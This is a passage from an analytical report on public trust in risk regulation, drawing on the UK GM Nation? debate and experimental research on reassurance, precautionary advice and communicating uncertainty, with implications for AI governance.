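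A team of academics led by Tom Horlick-Jones of Cardiff University evaluated the debate and commissioned MORI to put the form's 13 statements and other questions to a representative sample of 1,363 people. According to Ipsos' *GM Food*, 36 per cent of this sample opposed GM food, 13 per cent supported it, 39 per cent neither supported nor opposed it, and the rest did not know or did not answer. The 36 per cent is not quite comparable with the form's 54 per cent, because the survey question was about food and the form's was about growing crops. The nearest equivalent to "never" may be the 17 per cent who strongly opposed GM food, which would make the gap wider.

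The volunteers differed from everyone else far more about the benefits of GM crops than about the uncertainty.

| Share who agreed that | Feedback forms | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Not enough is known about the long-term effects of GM food on health | 93% | 85% |
| GM crops could benefit developing countries | 13% | 56% |
| GM crops could benefit consumers (on the form, through cheaper food) | 14% | 45% |
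| GM crops could benefit the environment (on the form, through less use of pesticides and fertilisers) | 14% | 44% |

Most of the country shared the volunteers' main doubt, but many people also thought GM crops might do some good. A minister who read only the forms would have known that people were worried but misjudged how many had made up their minds.

Self-selection can produce a gap of this size without anyone cheating. Coghlan (2003), in *UK public strongly rejects GM foods*, reports that observers at the meetings counted five opponents for every person who was neutral or in favour. The survey found 36 opponents for every 63 other people. If both counts are right, an opponent was roughly nine times as likely as anyone else to turn up. Collecting more forms would not have corrected this, because they would have come from the same sort of people. MORI's sample of 1,363 people can therefore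 be a better guide to national opinion than the 36,557 people who chose to respond.

The biotechnology industry's trade body went further. McCarthy reported in the New Zealand Herald that it accused campaign groups of orchestrating nearly 80 per cent of the forms, and said this was proved by "cluster analysis", which groups people who gave similar answers. Grant rejected the claim. The industry's figure probably came from the board's own analysis, which put 47 per cent of respondents in a group "implacably" opposed to GM and 32 per cent in one "somewhat" opposed, a total of 79 per cent. But similar answers are only evidence that people hold similar opinions, which they can do without an organised campaign. When the board checked 200 of the written answers for signs of coordination, it found three people who had copied out the same list of questions.

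### What happened when people learned more

When the 77 members of the small groups first met, most had no fixed position and felt they knew too little to have one. Two weeks later they were more willing to accept some benefits of GM, especially in medicine and for developing countries. But they were also more doubtful about its other benefits and more worried about every major risk, and in particular more convinced that nobody knew enough about the long-term effects on health. The board concluded that the more people engage with the subject, "the harder their attitudes and more intense their concerns". Even so, the group members wanted ministers to delay GM crops until there had been more trials, firm regulation and proof of benefits to society, whereas most of the volunteers wanted no GM crops at all.

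This is evidence against the deficit model, which predicts that people who learn more about a technology will object to it less, but it is not conclusive. A random sample of 77 people has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and the board had no comparison group that met twice without studying GM crops in between. According to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*, Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend wrote to *Nature* disputing the board's use of these groups as evidence that the wider public resembled the volunteers. The organisers replied by playing down that use and stressing what the groups showed about how views change.

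Coghlan quotes the board's admission that most of the group members relied on second-hand accounts of research, "often from interested parties". They could hardly have used the official reviews, which came out in July, when the debate was nearly over. The science review found gaps in knowledge but no verifiable ill effects in people or animals after seven years of eating GM products. It identified harm to farmland wildlife as the most important environmental issue. The group members' growing worry about health may therefore have been excessive. A defender of the deficit model could say that they had been given too little good information, so their reaction doesn't show that information fails to help.

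Opinion in the country as a whole moved the other way. When MORI asked people the same question about GM food at three points in 2003, opposition fell from 56 per cent in February to 46 per cent in June and 36 per cent by late summer. Support hardly changed, so people had mainly moved from opposition to having no view either way. The debate can't have caused much of this shift, since only about one person in 3,000 went to a meeting.

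### A decision already made?

Many participants suspected that the government had already made up its mind and would ignore whatever they said. They often mentioned BSE, from which they concluded that a government may lack the knowledge to make the right decision and can be too close to producers. Grant recalls in the Open University's *the GM Nation review* that when he toured the country trying to persuade people to take part, they wanted to know whether the debate was "a put-up job" and a smokescreen. He pressed Beckett to state publicly how she would use the results, and she promised to take account of them and to respond.

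Michael Meacher, who was environment minister until June 2003, gave the sceptics some support after leaving office. He called the funding "cheese-paring" and said the government "didn't actually want too many people getting into this debate". This is his reading of his former colleagues' motives, but Grant also thought the debate was underfunded. He said the board ran it "on empty" even after ministers had doubled the budget to £500,000 and allowed more time.

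Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues (2006), who evaluated the debate, call it innovative in *On evaluating the GM Nation?* but find important flaws in its design and execution, which they attribute partly to lack of time, money and expertise. Participants generally enjoyed the events and thought the organisers were fair, though some complained that too few GM supporters came for a proper argument. The board was slow to say what the debate was for, and listed its objectives only after the evaluators asked. When the evaluation came out in February 2004, Nick Pidgeon, one of its authors, said its survey confirmed much of what the board had found about public concern, but that outright opposition was "probably lower" than the debate had suggested, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report*.

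The House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee was harsher. Its *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003) calls the debate "an opportunity missed" because it mostly failed to reach people who did not already have a view. The committee blamed the government for providing too little money and far too little time.

### The decision of March 2004

Beckett announced the government's policy on 9 March 2004. The trials had tested three crops genetically modified to survive powerful weedkillers. In January the government's scientific advisers had warned that two of them, beet and oilseed rape, would harm wildlife if grown as they were in the trials. Beckett said Britain would oppose both. She agreed in principle to the third, a maize for animal feed, on two conditions. Farmers would have to grow it as in the trials or in another way that did not harm the environment, and the company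 would have to monitor weedkiller use and submit new evidence if it wanted to renew its permit in 2006. She also proposed a code of practice for keeping GM and ordinary crops apart, and said she would consult on compensation, paid by the GM industry, for farmers whose crops were affected.

The Conservative spokesman, John Whittingdale, told Beckett that the debate had shown 90 per cent of the public to be against GM crops, and asked what the point of it had been. According to Hansard (2004), Beckett replied that the commission that proposed the debate had never intended a referendum. She was right, and Whittingdale's figure was far too high, since neither the forms nor the survey had found close to 90 per cent of the whole public opposed. But publishing percentages from tens of thousands of forms made it likely that somebody would treat them as votes.

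No GM crop followed. On 31 March Bayer CropScience, the only company with permission to grow GM maize in Britain, abandoned the variety. Times Higher Education (2004) reported that Bayer blamed the constraints the government had placed on its approval and called the maize "economically non viable". Beckett did not expect any planting before spring 2005, and the permit ran out in October 2006, so Bayer could have counted on two growing seasons at most.

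Rowe and colleagues judge that the debate had only minor influence. The government's decision on each of the three crops followed the scientific advice, so ministers would probably have made the same decisions without the debate. The debate may have had more influence on the conditions. Participants had asked for strong regulation and protection from cross-contamination, and Beckett told MPs that the new rules met the public's wishes. If the conditions made the maize unprofitable, public caution helped keep it out of British fields. But the advice on separating crops came from the commission, and ministers might have imposed the same conditions anyway.

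### Can consultation restore trust?

Wynne thinks that a consultation meant to restore trust is likely to fail. He argues that scientific and government institutions made a show of abandoning the deficit model, which attributed public distrust to a lack of facts, and then kept reinventing it. Officials said instead that the public lacked trust, did not understand that science is uncertain, or did not appreciate the benefits of new technology. Each explanation places the fault with the public, so the institutions need not ask whether people have good reason to distrust them. Wynne's main example is the government's ten-year plan for science, published in July 2004. In it, the government promised earlier public debate so that technologies would not be "held back by public scepticism", and invited people to discuss the impacts of new technologies but not who wanted them and why.

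People who detect this purpose will treat the consultation as promotion, and participants in *GM Nation?* had some reason to do so. Anna Bradley, a board member, said at the 2003 seminar that the board had faced the question of whether the debate was to be "PR or engagement". Meacher told Parliament that the government would judge the outcome by the opportunities it gave people to understand the issues better and reach their own judgement (Hansard, 2003), a test ministers could have passed without reconsidering anything themselves.

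The design of the debate counts against calling it promotional. A government that only wanted to promote GM crops would not have put opponents of the crops on the board, let members of the public shape the questions, or allowed the board to publish such a hostile result. Participants also seem to have distinguished between the organisers, whom they thought independent, and the ministers who would receive the report, whose intentions they doubted. An arm's-length board can make a debate fair, but it has no power to make anyone act on the outcome.

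The debate did not raise confidence among the wider public. In July 2002, 20 per cent of people told MORI they felt confident that the government regulated GM food adequately. After the debate the figure was 19 per cent, while the share who did not feel confident had risen from 41 to 55 per cent. That rise is hard to interpret because only 296 people answered the question in 2002, and answers to the other statements in the same list also shifted sharply, so differences in how the two surveys were carried out may be partly responsible. Also, hardly any of the people in the later survey can have taken part in the debate.

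Robert May, a former government chief scientific adviser, complained that the public expects life to be free of risk. Wynne calls this a myth. He says people assume that any new technology will bring surprises, and they want the authorities to admit this, plan for them, and answer for the purposes behind the technology. The debate's small groups fit this description well, since they asked for tests, regulation and benefits to society rather than a ban. The volunteers fit it less well. More than half would not accept GM crops on any terms, and nearly a fifth demanded no risk of contamination at all.

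### Which comes first, trust or acceptance?

Wynne and the institutions he criticises agree that mistrust helps to explain why people reject a technology, but disagree about who is to blame for the mistrust. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, question whether mistrust comes before rejection. They compare two explanations of why people who trust the regulators of GM food are more likely to find the food acceptable. In the "causal chain" account, people who trust the regulators think the risks are lower, and therefore accept the food. In the "associationist" account, people start with a general feeling about GM food, good or bad, and their answers about its risks, benefits and regulators all express that feeling.

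*Trust in Risk Regulation* supports the associationist view, based on three sets of data on the British public. It finds that trust reflects how acceptable people find GM food rather than causing it, and that a general good or bad feeling accounts for much of the variation in all the answers. If so, a government can't make people accept a technology by first persuading them to trust its regulator. A poll that finds low trust in the regulator may mostly be measuring dislike of the product.

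Correlations between people's answers are limited evidence about what causes what. An experiment that changed people's trust in a regulator and then measured their view of the technology would be more convincing. Participants in *GM Nation?* also gave reasons for distrusting the government that were unrelated to genetic modification. Someone who distrusted ministers because of BSE, and distrusted GM crops because ministers seemed to favour them, was moving from distrust of government to distrust of the technology, as the causal account describes.

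In MORI's 2002 survey of five subjects, 75 per cent of people called radioactive waste a bad thing and 44 per cent said the same of GM food, yet about as many trusted the government to tell the truth about one as about the other. If trust only expressed people's feelings about a subject, fewer should have trusted the government on radioactive waste than on GM food. This does not refute Poortinga and Pidgeon, because trusting a government to tell the truth is not the same as trusting it to regulate. But it does suggest that their finding may explain why some people trust the regulator of GM food more than others do, while a government's record has more to do with how far the public trusts it overall.

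Canada's argument that trust "makes adoption possible" depends on the causal account being true of AI. If the associationist account is closer to the truth, Canadians will come to trust AI regulators after they find AI products they like, and public confidence in a regulator will be poor evidence of how well it does its job.

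## Does reassurance backfire?

Reassurance backfires when a message meant to lower worry raises it. People who say this happens may mean any of three things. *Immediate backfire* happens when people become more worried as soon as they hear the message. *Delayed backfire* happens when a message does no harm until events contradict it, as they did with BSE. *Precaution backfire* happens when the authorities announce a safety measure, perhaps to calm people, and the announcement alarms them.

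If immediate backfire were common, promotion would not help even a government that cared only about getting people to use AI. Delayed backfire would deter such a government only if it expected to still be in office when the bad news came. Precaution backfire would give it a reason to keep quiet about the dangers it was guarding against.

### Denials that raise worry at once

The BPS Research Digest (2012) describes two small experiments on vaccines by Cornelia Betsch and Katharina Sachse. In the first, 115 people imagined that they had an eight-month-old baby and that a doctor had recommended a vaccine against an invented disease. They read claims that supposedly came from the internet, for instance that multiple vaccines overwhelm a baby's immune system, and then read denials of those claims. Half read weak denials, which said there was "only sporadic evidence" of the danger, and half read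 strong denials, which said there was "no evidence". People who read the strong denials thought the vaccine was riskier and were less willing to have the child vaccinated than those who read the weak ones.

British officials used almost the same words about BSE, and many people evidently believed them. Betsch and Sachse's second experiment suggests why. They told some of the 119 participants that the denials came from a drug company, and others that they were from a government health department. Strong denials backfired only when attributed to the company, which participants trusted less.

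Betsch and Sachse suggested two explanations. An absolute denial might draw attention to a possible risk, or people who disagree with a claim might look harder for counter-arguments when someone states it more strongly. The second experiment fits the counter-argument explanation better, since an absolute denial should draw attention to the risk whoever makes it.

These experiments provide little evidence for a general rule. The first had fewer than 60 people in each group, so it would often have missed a difference smaller than about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Small experiments that do find an effect therefore tend to exaggerate it. Every participant read either a strong or a weak denial, so the results show that a strong denial can do worse than a weak one, but not that either does worse than saying nothing.

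The broader idea that correcting people makes them hold their beliefs more strongly became popular after 2010, when two political scientists reported this effect in two of their five studies. Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for it on a much larger scale. Their five experiments, with more than 10,100 people, tested corrections on 52 issues, including polarised issues, where people should be most likely to resist. None of the corrections backfired. Other researchers have also failed to reproduce the effect, although some still dispute how rare it is.

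Wood and Porter's result makes it less likely that people generally respond to unwelcome facts by believing the opposite. It does not contradict Betsch and Sachse, because someone can accept a fact and still decide against the product. The Psychologist, a British magazine, describes a randomised trial of American government messages about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Debunking the supposed link with autism reduced some false beliefs but also reduced people's intention to vaccinate, so a government that measured only beliefs would have counted the messages as a success.

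On this evidence, reassurance can backfire immediately, but mainly when the audience distrusts the speaker, and especially when the speaker makes absolute claims. A government that most people trust can probably reassure them without an immediate backfire.

### Reassurance that events contradict

A government has more to lose from being wrong when people believe it. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) tested how people react to such an error in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*. In November 2020, before the effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccines was widely known, they asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a new vaccine on the news.

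Half of the participants, chosen at random, read a confident announcement that the vaccine was 60 per cent effective, that it would "significantly drive down the infection rate", and that the government would be able to lift its restrictions. The other half read that the vaccine was between 50 and 70 per cent effective and that the data did not allow a more precise estimate. In this version, the representative also said that there might be things nobody knew yet and that the vaccine would "hopefully" reduce infections. Both groups then read that a week had passed and that, according to the most reliable research, the vaccine was closer to 40 per cent effective.

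Batteux and colleagues had expected the confident announcement to do better at first, but before the bad news the two groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to have the vaccine. After the news, trust and willingness fell in both groups, and they fell further among people who had read the confident version. The difference between the two falls was 0.34 standard deviations on each measure, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.56. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read the confident announcement would have lost more trust about 60 per cent of the time.

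The bad news itself did far more damage in both groups than the choice of wording did. After the bad news, people who had read the confident version clearly trusted the representative less than the other group did, but the difference between the groups in willingness to be vaccinated was smaller and could have been due to chance.

The experiment can't show exactly what people were punishing. The two announcements differed in several ways, including the range, the explanation for it and the promise about restrictions. The confident speaker was also further off, since 40 is 20 below 60 but only 10 below the bottom of the 50 to 70 range. Some participants may have objected to the size of the error rather than to the overconfidence.

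It is also uncertain how well the result applies to a real scandal. The participants read the announcement and its contradiction in one sitting, whereas people who heard an assurance years ago may have forgotten it, though news coverage can remind them. The announcement was about how well a vaccine worked, and people might react more strongly if a product harmed them after they had been told it was safe.

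Research in other fields gives mixed support. Batteux and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged intelligence forecasters after a terrorist attack and found those who had admitted uncertainty more credible and less to blame. In another, investors lost trust in forecasters who had ignored uncertainty, but did not withdraw their money. A study of geological forecasts found no evidence that, when something unlikely happened, forecasters who had expressed certainty lost more credibility than those who had expressed uncertainty.

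Some people say they reacted this way to real announcements. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35 per cent said that what scientists and politicians had told them about COVID-19 made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of these, about 61 per cent felt that key information was missing, and about 91 per cent blamed communication they could not understand. But people are not always good judges of why they hold an opinion, and the survey left out everyone whom the same messages had persuaded.

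### Safety measures that raise concern

Research on mobile phones suggests that telling people what precautions the authorities are taking does not make them feel safer, or at least cannot be relied on to do so, although advocates of openness often assume that it will.

In 2000 a British expert group found that the balance of evidence showed no harm to health from mobile phones, but it recommended a precautionary approach until scientists knew more. The Department of Health then published two leaflets, one about phones and one about phone masts. In the phone leaflet, the department admitted to "significant gaps" in scientific knowledge. It advised people to keep calls short, to discourage children under 16 from making inessential calls, and to consider how much of a handset's energy the body absorbs.

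Barnett, Timotijevic and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,742 people about this advice in *Public responses to precautionary information from the department of health (UK)* (2007). Only 15 per cent had come across the phone leaflet and 10 per cent the mast leaflet, and those who had were generally more concerned. *Precautionary Advice about Mobile Phones*, by the same team, reports a study of 173 volunteers in late 2005. Between 50 and 60 per cent said that each piece of advice increased their concern.

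These surveys can't show that the leaflets caused the concern, since worried people are more likely to pick up a leaflet about a danger. The 173 volunteers' reports of how the advice made them feel were also unrelated to how worried they were about phones or whether they planned to use them less. People who said the advice "increases my concern" may have been describing a passing reaction rather than lasting worry.

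Experiments have examined the first of these problems. In *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, Wiedemann and Schütz (2005) gave 246 students and employees at the University of Innsbruck a short text about "electrosmog", a popular name for the electromagnetic fields around phones and masts. Everyone read that an international commission considered the existing exposure limits adequate. Three-quarters also read about one of three precautions: keeping exposure as low as possible, keeping masts away from places such as schools, or setting stricter limits. On average, people who read about a precaution felt more threatened than those who did not. The effect was modest, with the type of text accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers.

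In a second experiment, Wiedemann and Schütz told some of their 84 participants that many local authorities wanted residents to have a say in where masts went. This did not make them feel significantly more threatened, but it lowered their trust in the protection of public health by roughly half a standard deviation. In both experiments, some texts also said that scientists saw substantial uncertainty about whether the protection was sufficient. That statement had no detectable effect, so the precaution alarmed people rather than the admission of uncertainty.

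Later studies tested the effect on larger and more varied samples. *When precaution creates misunderstandings* (Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues, 2013) repeated the work in nine countries. *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field* (Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft, 2016) used a sample of working-age Australians. In *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects* (Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues, 2025), Germans and Greeks answered questions about 5G.

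| Experiment | Participants | What happened when people read about precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Wiedemann and Schütz, first experiment | 246 Austrian students and university staff | Perceived threat rose |
| Wiedemann and Schütz, second experiment | 84 Austrian students and university staff | Trust fell; no significant change in perceived threat |
| Wiedemann and colleagues | 3,902 students in nine countries | Perceived risk rose in some tests, by less than before; no support for a calming effect |
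| Boehmert and colleagues | 1,717 Australians | No significant change in perceived risk |
| Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues | 727 Germans and 721 Greeks | One of three risk measures rose in Germany, by about 0.2 standard deviations; none rose in Greece; no loss of trust |

*A systematic review of health risk communication about EMFs from wireless technologies* (Boehmert, Freudenstein and Wiedemann, 2019) pooled the earlier experiments. Information about precautions raised the perceived risk of phones by 0.16 standard deviations and of masts by 0.17, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. With effects of this size, a randomly chosen person who has read about a precaution will be more worried than a randomly chosen person who hasn't about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the information had no effect.

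The effect is small, but it is a problem for advocates of openness. Nobody has established that phones harm people at the permitted levels of exposure, so a reader who became more worried probably moved further from the evidence. The text about precautions was true but left people with a less accurate view, much as Stephen John feared when he argued that openness can mislead. Governments have also been too optimistic about reassurance. The Australian Government expects its safety institute to reinforce public confidence in AI, but the research on phones gives little reason to think that announcing such protections calms people.

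It is less clear why precautions alarm people. One plausible reason is that people treat a precaution as evidence of what the authorities know, just as most of us would wonder about a building whose owner suddenly installed extra fire doors. Timotijevic and Barnett (2006), in *Managing the Possible Health Risks of Mobile Telecommunications*, held focus groups in Britain and found that people interpreted precautions partly through their view of the institutions behind them. Some who were already protesting against mobile phone masts saw the precautions as confirmation that they had been right to worry.

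The Innsbruck texts may also have made readers suspicious. One told Austrians that Switzerland had made its limits ten times stricter, which implied that the Swiss were better protected. Another said that communities were demanding that masts be kept away from schools, which does not mean that anyone had agreed to it. Both came straight after the statement that existing limits were adequate. A government might reassure people more by announcing its own measures, but the British leaflets did this and most of the volunteers still said the advice increased their concern.

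The contradiction does not seem to be the main problem. Boehmert and colleagues explained it to some of their Australian participants by saying that the advice was only meant to give options to people who were already concerned, and this made no difference. They told others how well the precautions worked. These participants rated phone calls made without precautions as more dangerous, by 0.33 standard deviations, but did not change their rating of calls made with precautions. The Germans who read about 5G reacted in a similar way.

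This response is sensible. Someone who learns how many lives seat belts save should think worse of driving without one. An official explaining in 1990 why the ban on cattle offal mattered should have wanted people to worry more about slaughterhouses that ignored it. Most of the earlier experiments measured only how threatening or risky people found the technology, without specifying whether anyone took precautions, so some of the backfire they found may have been this reasonable caution.

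Some worry can also be useful. Among Barnett's 173 volunteers, worry was the strongest predictor of whether people intended to change their phone use. The government hoped that its leaflets would reduce concern and that people would follow the advice, but these aims conflict. The extra worry does not seem to make people feel ill. *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses* reports an experiment in which 137 people thought they were being exposed to a wireless network. Those who had read precautionary advice reported no more symptoms than the rest.

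Dolan and Rowley (2009), who worked for two of the phone industry's trade associations, drew a stronger conclusion in *The Precautionary Principle in the Context of Mobile Phone and Base Station*. They cited the experimental evidence of increased concern to argue against taking precautions without reliable evidence of a hazard. Their argument is reasonable if the danger is imaginary, because the precaution then produces only worry. But the offal ban would easily have been worth a small rise in worry. The experiments show that governments should not adopt safety measures to calm people, but they leave open whether to adopt them for safety.

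### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

Delayed backfire matters more if a government can't quickly win back the trust it lost, as the psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993). He attributed disputes over risk to distrust rather than to public ignorance or irrationality. He saw this distrust as a side effect of participatory democracy, amplified by technological and social changes. In his research on nuclear power, he found that bad news lowered people's trust much more than good news raised it. He called this the asymmetry principle, meaning that trust is much easier to destroy than to create.

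The asymmetry need not be a bias, because well-calibrated trust can behave in the same way. Suppose people think there is an 80 per cent chance that a regulator is honest. An honest regulator would cover up a serious fault in one year out of 100, a dishonest one in 20 out of 100, and the public always finds out. After a year without a cover-up, people should raise their estimate only to 83 per cent, because a dishonest regulator would usually have had a clean year too. After a cover-up, they should lower it to 17 per cent. It would then take about 14 clean years to return to 80 per cent.

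The size of the asymmetry depends on the kind of good news. Suppose an honest regulator publishes a damning report on its own mistakes in 20 years out of 100, and a dishonest one does so in one year out of 100. A single such report should raise the estimated probability that the regulator is honest from 17 per cent back to 80. Routine good news does little for trust because untrustworthy institutions can produce it too.

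Later studies found that the asymmetry also depends on what people already think. In *New Information and Social Trust*, Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002) reported two surveys about the nuclear power and food industries. People who distrusted an industry still trusted it less than others did after hearing good news about it. In the nuclear survey, they also found bad news more informative than good news. Trust and distrust both tended to persist, so trust may be less fragile than Slovic's principle suggests.

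Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, asked 396 people in Britain how various events would affect their trust in the regulation of GM food. Bad events affected trust more than good ones overall, but much of this difference arose because more people opposed GM food than supported it. People with clear views for or against it interpreted events to fit those views. Bad events still had the greater effect only among people in the middle.

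This exception matters because the undecided are often the people a government most wants to reassure. Poortinga and Pidgeon also asked what would maintain trust. The most important measures included labelling GM products, making companies liable for damage, consulting the public, and providing a test that could detect GM produce. Most of these would help people identify GM food, avoid it or hold someone responsible for it, rather than just tell them it was safe.

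Trust in government can also recover faster than Slovic's principle predicts. In Britain it was back to its 1991 level about a year after Dorrell's announcement, but by then voters had replaced the government.

### When reassurance is likely to fail

Absolute claims are risky for a speaker who doesn't know how much the audience trusts them. Betsch and Sachse advised organisations in this position to use moderate denials. A government department is often in this position, because it speaks to both people who trust it and people who don't.

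A reassurance is also likely to fail if the evidence is still changing. In Batteux's experiment, overconfidence did not increase trust at first and reduced it later, so it was not worth the risk even if contradiction was unlikely. When confidence does increase trust at first, a government has to weigh that gain against the chance of being wrong.

Broad claims are easier to contradict than narrow ones. A statement that a hospital's scan-reading software misses 2 per cent of tumours is wrong only if the software misses a different share, but a failure in any AI system, including one the minister did not know about, can contradict a statement that "AI is safe". Stating the conditions under which a claim holds, as officials failed to do with beef, also makes it narrower.

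Burnham's statement about the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions was a kind of reassurance that is less likely to backfire. Claimants could check what he said about payments against their bank accounts, and he limited what he said about stolen data to the evidence so far. If investigators had later found a theft, people would have had less reason to think he had misled them than if he had ruled one out.

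## Does admitting risk and uncertainty cost trust?

A government that admits it is unsure of a figure usually loses little trust if it gives a range, and somewhat more if it says only that the figure is uncertain. When it admits that a product has drawbacks, people may trust the government more but want the product less. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on official statistics, vaccines and nuclear power, and only part of it applies to AI.

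### Ranges and words

Officials often fear that people will mistake an admission of uncertainty for incompetence. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third saw the figure with a note that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

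Across the four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and the sentence lowered it by 0.55. About 65 per cent of the time, a randomly chosen person who had seen only the number would trust it more than a randomly chosen person who had read the sentence. For the range, this would be about 54 per cent. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number, while the sentence lowered it by 0.21 standard deviations.

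Some of this loss of trust is healthy. As van der Bles and colleagues point out, people who had not realised that the unemployment figure is an estimate should trust it a little less once they know. But the sentence made the figure seem much more uncertain than the range did, although the two were meant to be equivalent. Vague words may reduce trust more because people imagine the error is larger than it is.

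People were also poor at judging how much uncertainty there was. In the second experiment, some participants saw a range half or twice as wide, or read that the figure could be "slightly" or "a lot" higher or lower. This made no significant difference to how uncertain they thought the number was. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had poor resolution. They may have had no way to tell whether a range was wide or narrow for an unemployment figure. If so, a government that publishes a range should explain whether it is wide or narrow for that kind of figure.

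A government can also disclose uncertainty in a way that readers don't notice. People who read "an estimated 116,000" and people who read "116,000" thought the figure was equally certain. An official who adds the word "estimated" can therefore claim to have been open without making most readers more aware of the uncertainty.

In a field experiment in October 2019, the BBC News website showed readers different versions of an article about unemployment, and 1,531 of them answered questions about it. Some versions gave the rate as 3.9 per cent, and others added that it was between 3.7 and 4.1 per cent. Readers noticed the range, but trusted the number and the statisticians no less. However, they already rated the statisticians above 5 on a seven-point scale, so the result may not hold for a source that people distrust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*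 (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports much the same result for COVID-19 statistics, from a larger experiment with 10,519 people. A range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but did not affect trust in its source.

An average effect can be small because people react in opposite ways. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier studies in which the government gave ranges for environmental health risks. Across those studies, 25 to 49 per cent of participants took the range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 per cent took it as a sign of the opposite.

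### Admitting drawbacks

People may react differently to an unwelcome fact than to an uncertain number. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) studied this by having representative samples of more than 13,000 Americans and Danes read descriptions of a hypothetical vaccine. Some descriptions openly stated drawbacks, such as being less effective or less safe than a flu vaccine. Others were vague and reassuring, calling the vaccine "sufficiently effective" or its side effects "acceptable".

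Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to be vaccinated but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered their trust and made them more likely to believe conspiracy theories. Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns report in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty* that openness reduced willingness barely more than vagueness did.

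The vaccine in the candid description was worse than a flu vaccine, so people who became less willing to take it were responding sensibly to the facts, and their reluctance is not really a cost of candour. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen calls this hesitancy "reason-based" and says the authorities can still explain why the vaccine may be worth having. A doctor can discuss a named side effect with a patient more easily than a vague suspicion that officials are hiding something.

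In April 2021, Kerr and colleagues gave 1,959 unvaccinated British adults under 50 one of two texts about COVID-19 vaccines, based on real official messages. The persuasive text was a shortened page from the National Health Service website that described the vaccines as "safe and effective". The balanced text included results from a clinical trial, the frequency of common side effects, and a statement that nobody knew how long immunity would last. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the information or the people who produced it, or in their intention to be vaccinated, so candour does not appear to have reduced either in this case.

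In a second experiment, 1,034 British adults read either a persuasive or a balanced text about building a nuclear power station. The persuasive text came from government policy documents, and the balanced text added drawbacks and uncertainties. People who read the balanced text trusted the information more (by 0.17 standard deviations) and its authors more (by 0.20), but they were less likely to support the power station. No group read neither text, so the experiment can't show whether the persuasive text raised support, the balanced text lowered it, or both.

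In both experiments, the balanced text gained the most trust among people who were already sceptical of the product, the group a promotional campaign most needs to win over. Among the 14 per cent of participants who were keenest on the vaccines, the persuasive text did slightly better. But Kerr and colleagues did not tell participants who had written the texts, so they did not test whether balanced information would make people trust a government more if they already distrusted it.

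Candour means expressing only as much doubt as the evidence supports. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its public statement on vaccines and autism from saying there was no link to saying that a link could not be ruled out. *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines*, a 2026 paper in *Science*, reports an experiment with 2,989 American adults. People who read the newer text thought vaccines were riskier, were less willing to be vaccinated, and trusted the CDC less. The evidence against a link is strong, so the newer text gave readers a less accurate picture. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026), says it can create doubt "out of proportion to the evidence".

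### What happens when a ministry counts uptake

Suppose a ministry wants both trust and support for a nuclear power station, and tests Kerr's two texts before printing a leaflet. If it measures only support, it will choose the persuasive text, even though the balanced one earns more trust. It will then print the less candid leaflet even if nobody there intends to mislead anyone.

The same problem arises with accurate reassurance. *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions*, a trial with 8,998 people by Sudharsanan, Favaretti and colleagues, found that presenting the risk of a side effect in more reassuring ways raised willingness to be vaccinated by up to 6.1 percentage points. Such reassurance was reasonable if the risk was small. But a ministry that looked only at willingness could not tell whether reassurance had corrected an exaggerated fear or hidden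 a real danger.

Petersen's results suggest that a ministry seeking uptake would gain more from selective openness than from vagueness. According to Aarhus University, people became more supportive of the vaccine when they read specific neutral or positive facts. The ministry could therefore increase uptake by publishing detailed figures only when they are good. Each statement would be true, and the ministry would look open to anyone who did not know what was missing.

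This approach may not reduce trust until bad news arrives. Batteux and colleagues found that people lost more trust after a confident announcement than after an uncertain one, but the two announcements differed in several ways. In December 2020, Stedtnitz and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by showing 2,165 British adults a manufacturer's estimate of a hypothetical vaccine's effectiveness or safety. Everyone in the main comparison saw the same central estimate, but some also saw a range around it. After some unrelated questions, participants learned that the vaccine had performed at the bad end of that range.

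At first, the range did not make people less willing to have the vaccine. After the bad news about effectiveness, people who had seen a range were more willing to have it than those who had seen only the central estimate. The result for safety was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. People who had seen a range did not clearly rate the vaccine as safer or more effective after the news, so it is unclear why they were more willing to have it. The bad news also fell just within the range, and a government whose range turned out to be too narrow might not see the same benefit.

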